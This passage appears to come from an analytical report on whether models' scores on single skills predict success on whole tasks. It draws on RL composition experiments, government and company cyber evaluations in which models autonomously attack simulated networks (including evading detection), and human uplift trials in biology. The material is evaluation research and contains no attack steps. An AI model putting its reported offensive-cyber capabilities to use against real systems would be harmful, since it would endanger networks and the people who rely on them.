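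Training on two-function problems also changed the kinds of errors the model made on three-function problems. Yuan and colleagues had another AI model sort the responses by type of mistake. Before this training, the model mostly ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function, or misread how the functions were nested. Afterwards it never ignored the composition, and it failed mainly because of mistakes within a single function.

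This is good evidence that the model learned a general way of combining functions. It does not show that training created the ability from nothing, because the model already solved 5% of three-function problems at the start.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first trained the model on worked examples of arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which later problems used earlier answers. Reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on these chains when the worked examples had included some two-problem chains, but produced no improvement when they had included only separate problems, even though the model could solve those problems one at a time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this result as in tension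 with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

Their other main experiment is about choosing between skills, which is also part of composition. Some of the arithmetic problems are easier to solve by working forwards from the start and others by working backwards from the result. A model that had learned both methods picked one at random and solved 47% of the longer problems. After reinforcement learning, it matched the method to the problem and solved 96%. Models that had learned only one method did not improve on problems that suited the other.

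In two further studies, practising skills separately was not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills produced strong gains on each skill but little on problems that needed two of them together. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, used an artificial system of rewriting rules so that they could control everything the model had seen before. Reinforcement learning produced shortcuts that combined several rules, and the model reused them. This happened only when earlier training had organised the rules into procedures, not when the model had merely been exposed to the rules.

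### *Primitives and Paths*

These results conflict less if the effect of training depends on what the model can do beforehand, as *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues. The paper measures this starting point in two ways. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. "Atomic primitive coverage" is how reliably the model performs each component skill when tested on it alone, scored by the weakest skill.

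If a model scores high on both the component skills and whole problems, it is in the amplification regime, where training makes existing solutions more frequent. If it has the component skills but almost never produces a whole solution, it is composition-limited, which corresponds to composition failure. If both scores are low, it is acquisition-limited and needs to learn the missing skills. If it solves whole problems but fails the component tests, Qu calls this a "diagnostic mismatch" and treats it as a sign that the tests or the list of skills may be wrong.

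Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping the tens digit if the sum exceeds 9. Starting from 58214, F gives 82145, and G then gives 12145. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the final answer, so a lucky guess could not earn a reward.

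Three small models learned from different sets of worked examples and then all went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each one solved new problems on a single attempt, before and after it:

| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 compositions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
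| F only, then 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 compositions | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G separately, then 300 compositions | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models that learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, so their independence baseline was close to 100%. However, none of them solved any of the 150 new problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning left both Qwen models at zero and raised Gemma to 48%.

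In the training logs, Qu found a likely reason for the difference. Before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes gave the training something to reward. After training, Gemma still solved only about half of the new problems, 48% on one attempt and 50% within 64. These figures are averages over three training runs, so each run may have mastered about half of the problems, or some runs may have done much better than others.

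One hundred worked compositions were enough to change the outcome for the Qwen models. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems solved from 6% to 45% for Qwen3 and from 5% to 31% for Qwen2.5.

Qwen3's results also include evidence for both sides of the dispute. After 100 compositions, reinforcement learning raised its pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it could solve many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. After 300 compositions, its pass@64 was already 89% before reinforcement learning, and most of the improvement was in how often it succeeded on the first attempt. The same procedure seemed to add a new ability in the first case and amplify an existing one in the second. Experiments of this kind cannot fully settle whether an ability is new because, as Qu notes, a limited number of attempts cannot distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one.

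### Failing a part and passing the whole

Some of Qu's models failed a test of a component skill but could use that skill as part of a full solution. The models that learned F alone and then saw 300 compositions had seen G only as part of a sequence. When tested on G alone, they got it right at most 1% of the time. Yet before reinforcement learning, they solved 2% to 9% of the new problems, all of which require G, at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised their single-attempt success rate to between 17% and 40%.

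A skill profile based on the isolated test would have listed G as missing. Under DINA, the correct solutions would then have had to count as guesses, even though the program had checked every step. This also weakens the case for treating a failed component test as firm evidence that a model cannot do the whole task, because the model may have the skill but not show it in the form the test requires.

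Knowing both operations separately still made compositions much easier to learn. After training on the same 300 worked compositions, Qwen3 scored 75% if it already knew F and G, but only 0.3% if it knew only F. It is less clear that component scores help predict the effect of reinforcement learning once an evaluator knows how often the model solves whole problems. Before reinforcement learning, two versions of Qwen2.5 had similar pass@64 scores, 9% and 7%, but scored 1% and 100% respectively on G alone. Afterward, their single-attempt success rates were 40% and 31% respectively. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not establish that component scores add predictive value.

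### Training on parts and training on whole tasks

Qu changed the worked examples and kept the reinforcement learning the same. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the problems used for reinforcement learning. Their tasks involve keeping track of a data structure, such as a list, as it changes. A single-skill task might give the list 1, 2, 3 and ask the model to insert a 4 before the last item. A composed task might add two more operations, deleting the first item and then inserting a 5 in second place, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. They trained one copy of each model on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps.

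Models trained on single operations got better at those operations, but the gains transferred poorly to sequences. Models trained on sequences got better at sequences and largely maintained or improved their performance on single operations.

The size of the difference depended on how the task combined its operations. Single-skill training helped a little when a task repeated one operation, such as insertion, but gave little or no gain for all three models tested when the task mixed insertions and deletions. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. Every version did the single steps almost perfectly, but the version trained on single steps soon fell to near zero as the whole tasks grew longer. The version trained on whole tasks did much better but also declined sharply.

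He and colleagues explain the poor transfer by two effects: errors compound over a long task, and the task leads the model into intermediate states that single-skill training rarely covers. They express this as a limit on the failure rate:

P(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, averaged over the situations in its single-skill training. Each situation has a ratio, which is the expected number of times it arises in a whole task that has gone correctly so far, divided by its share of the single-skill examples. C is the largest of these ratios.

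If a 20-step task contains the same mix of situations as the single-skill examples, C is 20. With an error rate of 1%, the failure rate is then at most 20%, close to the independence baseline's prediction of 18%.

Now suppose that long, heavily edited lists make up 2% of the single-skill examples but half of the steps in the whole task. If the model gets half of these wrong and everything else right, its error rate on the single-skill examples is still 1%, and the independence baseline still predicts that it will complete 82% of whole tasks. But each whole task now has ten difficult steps, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, so it will complete only about one task in a thousand. C is 500 here, which makes the limit useless.

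Such a model has no particular difficulty connecting steps, but it would appear to have a composition failure because the component test sampled the wrong situations. The tidy starting points discussed in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* create the same risk. Branching tasks add a further problem, since they can offer several possible next steps at once. Single-skill training never presents that situation, so even a perfect score on the single steps doesn't guarantee success on a branching task.

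Transfer from whole tasks to single skills is easier to explain. If the model cannot recover from a mistake, failing the first step means failing the whole task. A model that fails 5% of whole tasks can therefore fail at most 5% of first steps. This limit applies only to situations that occur at the start of a whole task, and it assumes that the model treats an operation the same way whether or not other operations follow. Qu's models, which could use G in a sequence but not alone, show that this assumption can be false.

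He and colleagues also ran a small trial on a more realistic task, a benchmark of software tool use. Training on requests that needed one function call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several worked well for both. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

### Composed training problems

Xu and colleagues used whole-task training on ordinary mathematics, with models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their method, Composition-RL, joins two existing problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. They designed it to get more use out of easy problems. Late in ordinary training, one model solved about 75% of its training problems on every attempt and so could learn nothing more from them.

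Models trained on joined problems did better on four competition mathematics benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original problems. The average gain was 2.2 points for the smallest model and 14.6 for the largest. Joined problems are also harder, so some of this gain may come from difficulty rather than practice at composition.

A model can also generate composed examples from its own answers to the parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with very small models that had learned to find a route across a single room. A fixed rule joined each model's routes across several rooms into one longer route, and the model then trained on these longer routes. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%, because its errors on single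 rooms carried over into the longer examples. On other tasks, Shin and colleagues found that a short period of such training could help reinforcement learning get started when the model rarely succeeded unaided. Qu's worked compositions helped in the same way.

### Component scores taken before training

These experiments show that component scores taken before post-training neither guarantee success on the whole task afterwards nor rule it out. In Qu's study, perfect scores on both operations were followed by final results of 0% and 48%, and a score of zero on G was followed by a final result of 23%.

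Testing the whole task before training is more informative, but it can also miss an ability that training will soon bring out. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the new problems. On the training problems, it succeeded at least 6 times in 128,000 attempts. At exactly that rate, it would average about 0.45 successes in 9,600 attempts, so no successes would be more likely than not. An evaluator would need around 64,000 attempts at that rate for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

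Qu also proposes giving a model the first steps of a correct solution and measuring how much more often it then completes the task. A large increase would suggest that the model can do the remaining steps but has trouble reaching them unaided. Qu calls this increase a "composition gap", but it is a different quantity from the gap measured on two-step questions.

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial, with the researchers knowing exactly which skills were necessary. Frontier models go through much more varied training, so they may already have practiced many kinds of composition. An evaluator may not be able to tell from the subject of that training which earlier test results are out of date.

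Yuan and colleagues showed this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the puzzle's basic skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. With no further Countdown practice, it solved 35% after reinforcement learning that included two-function string problems, but only about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

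## Cyber evaluations of single skills and whole attacks

Real hazardous tasks, unlike the artificial tasks in the post-training experiments, have no exact list of required skills. Evaluators can also rarely run one from start to finish. Cybersecurity is the main exception, because a model can attack a simulated company network without harming anyone, and a program can check whether the attack worked. One long run costs roughly $85 with some recent models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Evaluators can therefore repeat whole attacks and compare the results with the same models' scores on single skills.

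### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained security problems. The model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof of success. The suite has about 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require ten years or more in the field.

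AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whole attacks. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model begins with access to the network and then works without human help. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The designers of The Last Ones also planted at least one workable route through it.

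### Results from spring 2026

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs per task with up to 50 million tokens each. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, it completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, with up to 100 million tokens. No model had completed the range before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

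OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on both kinds of test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. These percentages would fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each, in which case GPT-5.5 had only three more successes in 105 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a figure that also appears in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

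AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5 a slightly higher figure, 3 of 10. It also reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

### What ten runs can show

A model can pass most expert tasks yet complete fewer than a third of whole attacks without having a composition failure. If it succeeded at each of the 32 steps just over 96% of the time, its independence baseline would be 30%, the same as Mythos Preview's completion rate in April.

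The expert-task score isn't a good estimate of each step's success rate. If every step were as hard as an expert task, the baseline would be 0.73³², or about 1 in 24,000. Most steps must therefore be much easier than expert tasks, or the model must recover from many of its failures. AISI's posts don't give success rates for steps tested alone, so outsiders can't calculate a baseline or a composition gap.

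The samples are also small. With three successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones twice as often as the older one, but if the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that its estimates can change appreciably with a later version of the same model.

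The average number of steps uses more of the data than the completion rate does, but a model that gets stuck never attempts the later steps. Mythos Preview's three complete runs in April account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, leaving the last 14 or so untested.

On Cooling Tower, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, before reaching the industrial controls. AISI likewise cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part. Shao and colleagues' distinction applies to both models, since they failed before they needed the later skills. The newer checkpoint's three completions show how risky it would have been to assume that industrial controls were beyond this model, although they do not prove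 that the older checkpoint already had the later skills.

### Token budgets

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could complete the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI limited many runs with older models to 10 million tokens. Under that limit, even a model with perfect scores on the narrow tasks would probably have failed the range.

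In AISI's data on cyber tasks and METR's on software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens, so its April completion rate probably underestimates what it could do with more tokens.

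AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that until about November 2025, many models stopped improving early in a run, even with larger token budgets. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long tasks. This is better evidence of trouble with composition than a single failed run, because extra tokens didn't remove the problem. Newer models gained much more from extra tokens, but AISI also gave its agents a tool for condensing their earlier work and could not precisely separate the effect of such software from the model's ability.

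### Similar parts, different wholes

If composition is a separate ability, some models should match on single skills but differ on whole attacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, may be an example. AISI found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

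Two models can get the same narrow scores because the tasks are too easy to separate them. This is a serious problem at the frontier, where Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six narrow tasks that take experts more than eight hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Easy tasks are less likely to explain why GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, because the expert tasks were still hard for models of that strength. The later Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6% of its attempts at them. However, the comparison with GLM-5.2 used only eight expert tasks.

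Token limits don't readily explain the match either. AISI first compared the models with 2.5 million tokens per narrow task, then repeated the comparison on the full suite with 50 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. The result on the range is weaker evidence because AISI ran each model only about ten times and has few ranges, though results on the others were broadly similar. AISI also did little to adapt its test software to the open-weight models, which may have held them back more on long tasks.

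GLM-5.2 may also lack a skill that the narrow tasks do not test. AISI states that these tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that the record of progress can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks enough security skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain planning over a long task. Starting the model at the next step, as in the milestone method that Højmark and colleagues examined, could help separate the two explanations, but AISI's post reports no such test.

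Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, shows the opposite mismatch. The British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a public benchmark of one component skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it reached the most severe outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6. The range evidently does not require that skill at the level the benchmark measures. A poor score on a hard test of one skill is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail at a whole attack, unless evaluators know how much of that skill the attack requires.

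### Irregular's three levels of testing

*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, describes three levels of testing. Task-level tests measure one skill, path-level tests measure a sequence that forms one branch of an attack, and campaign-level tests simulate a full attack with several possible routes. Irregular writes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. It calls these integration failures.

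This is the company's own account, from a post it labels a working draft. The scenarios are private, and the post contains no model results. The company lists measurements that would support the claim, such as how performance declines over longer interactions, but does not publish them. It also concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate risk. Integration failures would more naturally make those tests overestimate risk, because a model that fails at integration can do less on its own than its single-task scores suggest.

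Irregular has since published some aggregate results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this OpenAI model solved all 22 single tasks at least once, but only 7 of 11 scenarios, with an average success rate of 28% on the scenarios. A later post, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compares it with its successor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
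|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Success on the scenarios more than doubled, while scores on single tasks changed much less. Some of those smaller differences may come from noise or from changes to the test, since GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on single tasks were 4 to 6 points higher in the earlier post. Taken alone, the first four rows suggest that GPT-6 Astra improved mainly at composition.

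The last row weakens that reading, because GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of those challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. They require a model to find and exploit flaws in current products, with no planted weakness. Some may need several stages of work, so they don't purely test a component skill. Still, the single tasks left little room for such an improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 85% on finding and exploiting flaws and 94% on simulated network attacks.

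Weakness on individual parts could also explain many of the failed scenarios. Both models avoided detection in only about half of their attempts, so neither meets the condition of reliably passing every part. This weakness cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra did better, because the two models avoided detection at almost the same rate.

The independence baseline depends on how many tasks of each kind a scenario contains, which Irregular does not publish. If a scenario needed one task from each of the three domains, the averages in the table would predict success rates of 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. If it needed two from each, they would predict 17% and 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol's actual rate of 27% is between its two baselines.

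Irregular now scores the difficulty of its scenarios in a way that separates composition from the steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes the system, in which the designers rate each step and then give the whole scenario one rating for planning and orchestration:

total = planning rating / 5 + ln( Σ e^(sᵢ) − (n − 1) )

Here sᵢ is the difficulty of step *i* and *n* is the number of steps. Ratings usually run from 0 to 10. Because the formula adds exponentials, the hardest steps count most. Ten steps rated 5 give a total of about 7.3 before planning, and a planning rating of 5 raises it to 8.3. Planning can add at most two points, a limit the company calls its current best estimate.

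The planning rating is similar to a "combining" column in a Q-matrix, except that it describes how hard the task is for people and doesn't estimate any model's ability. An earlier version of the system rated only two kinds of ability. The new version adds four, of which only planning and orchestration is composition. The other three are component skills, so a model could do well on everything the earlier version rated and still fail a scenario because it lacked one of them.

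### Separate stages in AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan University, separately scores two stages of an attack, exploiting web applications and spreading through an internal network. The researchers tested six AI systems on both stages. The web stage contains 110 flaws in 15 real applications, and the network stage contains eight simulated networks with 156 machines.

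GPT-5.5 did best on both the web and network tasks. Averaged over three runs, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. Its pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of the three runs, was 28.2% for web and 43.9% for network. It found 31 of the 110 web flaws in at least one run but only 17 in two or more, so a single run would not reliably show which tasks the model can solve.

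The two scores can't show which stage is easier, because the web tasks allowed 150 actions and the network tasks 500, and the units of success differed. They also can't give a success rate for a whole attack, because the two stages used different targets and each network run started from an entry point that the researchers supplied, not one that the system had gained in the web stage.

Hints help show whether an agent failed to find a weakness or failed to exploit it. With more concrete information, GPT-5.5's success rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. Some failures therefore came from not finding the right place to work, but most remained even with the hints. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web flaws that lay two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those that lay six away. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to poor exploration, meaning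 that the agent never reached the flaw and so could not exploit it.

In the network stage, Liu and colleagues found that agents spent much of their effort on machines with no useful weakness and often failed to gather information that a later step needed. This looks more like a composition failure than a missing technical skill, but they based the finding on representative failures and did not test whether the agents could do each later step alone. Safety refusals also ended 12 of Claude Opus 4.7's runs on this stage, and the published success rates exclude those runs.

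### A network with no planted route

By August 2026, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing it on average. AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to work out its own sequence of steps.

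On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses and run experiments to test them, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

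AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capability rather than what a public user could get. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may have spared it some of the work of finding a way in.

These results are the strongest public evidence that frontier models can compose a long attack without a prepared route. They do not show how much of the advance over GPT-5.6 Sol came from better composition, because Zero Energy also requires stronger component skills, and Irregular's tests on real products suggest that GPT-6 Astra has them. Success on one whole task also may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly finished an attack on a weakly defended network with a planted route, but failed every time on a better defended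 network without one.

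## Human trials and uplift forecasts

The Astra models broke into Zero Energy with no human help, but many misuse scenarios involve a person working with a model. Uplift is what that person gains from the model, and the model's own success rate can understate or overstate it. Suppose a model can look up trains and compare hotels but does these steps in the wrong order. It may still be very useful to a traveller who knows to check the trains first. Another traveller may misread a model's correct warning that no train runs that day and book the hotel anyway.

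Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that trials test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They then define two ratios:

uplift = people with the model / people alone

synergy = people with the model / the better of people alone and the model alone

Suppose people plan 20% of trips correctly alone and the model plans 40% correctly alone. If people with the model get 60% right, uplift is 3 (60/20) and synergy is 1.5 (60/40). If they get only 30% right, uplift is 1.5 but synergy is 0.75, and they would have done better to leave the whole task to the model. Synergy above 1 is consistent with people supplying the composition, though they may instead be supplying a component skill.

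The uplift ratio becomes unstable when few people succeed without the model, and infinite when nobody does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of AI help with laboratory work that could have dangerous uses. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

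The tasks used harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Each task therefore required some composition as well as manual skill.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. The researchers also set an intermediate milestone for each task:

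| Task | Milestone, with AI | Milestone, internet only | Completed, with AI | Completed, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core task 1 (cell culture) | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Core task 2 | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Core task 3 | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| Additional task | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | – | – | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture completion comes closest. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group completing cell culture against 62% of the control group. The AI group also completed it about six days sooner on average.

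The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio on all three core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A later, unplanned analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI help modestly reducing the chance of success, leaving it unchanged or doubling it. They are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be designed to detect.

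AI help seems to have moved people further through the tasks without always getting them to the end. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each one except the last step of core task 2. In that task, 22 people with AI and 18 without it reached the milestone, but only 12 with AI and 14 without it finished. These counts are small enough that chance could explain the reversal. The chat records also suggest that the models lacked a component skill, since they often gave wrong specifics for this task. The AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

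On core task 3, 14 people in the AI group met the final standard, but only 10 reached the milestone. So at least four passed the whole task without passing the test of one part of it, as some of Qu's models did. This may be because the researchers lowered the final standard after the trial ended, though before they knew who had been in which group.

### Passing every stage is not finishing the project

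Hong and colleagues had participants do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, so the completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are not success rates for a whole project. The study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks.

Completing the core sequence therefore meant passing three component tests. Only nine people did so. The trial didn't test them on the joined project, so it can't show whether they would have succeeded or what the composition gap would have been. The rates probably overstate how many participants could have completed the project unaided.

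The independence baseline, applied to the stage results, predicts that 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would pass all three core tasks. The actual rates were about three and five times as high, respectively.

The trial's design explains part of the gap. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt core task 3, so the product counts cell culture twice. Leaving it out raises the predictions to 2.8% and 2.2%, or about four people across both groups, which is still fewer than the nine who passed. Differences between people probably explain much of the rest. Someone skilled or persistent enough to pass one hard task is more likely to pass another, and people who stop attending fail most tasks. Of the 25 participants who dropped out or missed many sessions, only four completed cell culture.

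### Written answers and practical work

AI help had a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

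The models alone often did even better than the people using them, so synergy was below 1. People didn't get everything the models could provide, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. The study used many of the same models as the laboratory trial, so newer models don't explain its larger effect.

The comparison was only partly randomized. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI according to a fixed rule. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, to one of these conditions for the longer tasks.

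A person taking a written test can submit the model's answer, but in a laboratory they must notice any errors in the answer, carry out the procedure by hand and decide what to do next. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to judge an answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a demonstration teaches manual technique better than text does. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

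Neither study isolates the effect of composition. A laboratory version of the three-way comparison would need an AI that could do the physical work alone, and the computer-based study shows only that people did not make full use of the models. A study could isolate the effect by giving some participants a correct plan and the others only the separate pieces of advice.

### From chatbots to agents

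In cybersecurity, an agent can do much of the work that a chatbot leaves to the user. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies at RAND, an American research institute. In the first, people had eight hours to attempt security puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The researchers found no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, and even those with technical skills found them very difficult.

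RAND's researchers later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

In this second study, the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices, and inferred that anyone able to install it could get similar results. That inference is plausible given how little the researchers contributed, but a trial with novices would test it directly.

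Both the models and the way people use them also differ in this comparison. A chatbot user carries out each suggestion, reports the result and chooses what to try next. An agent does all of this, so a user's poor composition matters less. But the 2026 models may also have had stronger component skills. RAND also observed one model using progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money.

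These were puzzles rather than whole attacks, and nobody was defending the systems. Even so, the first study's finding of little uplift poorly predicted what the same puzzles would require eight months later. A human trial measures uplift from a particular combination of model, software and user, and its result can go out of date when any of them changes.

### Small gains over 32 steps

A forecast built from component scores can change sharply when those scores barely move. Take a harmless task with 32 steps, as many as The Last Ones has. If one failure ends the attempt, the independence baseline is the success rate per step raised to the power of 32:

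| Success per step | Average failures expected in 32 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.32 | 72% |

Success on the whole task can therefore rise from 3% to 72% without any new skill or better composition. A CDM that classifies skills only as present or absent might give the model the same skill profile throughout, because 90% already looks like mastery.

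Small component tests are not precise enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose an evaluator tests one typical step 20 times and the model passes every time. The evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above 86%. A model with an 86% success rate on every step would complete fewer than 1% of whole tasks.

Recovering from errors can raise the whole-task success rate as much as better skills can. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a check that repairs half of the failures raises whole-task success from 3% to 19%, and one that repairs nine in ten raises it to 72%.

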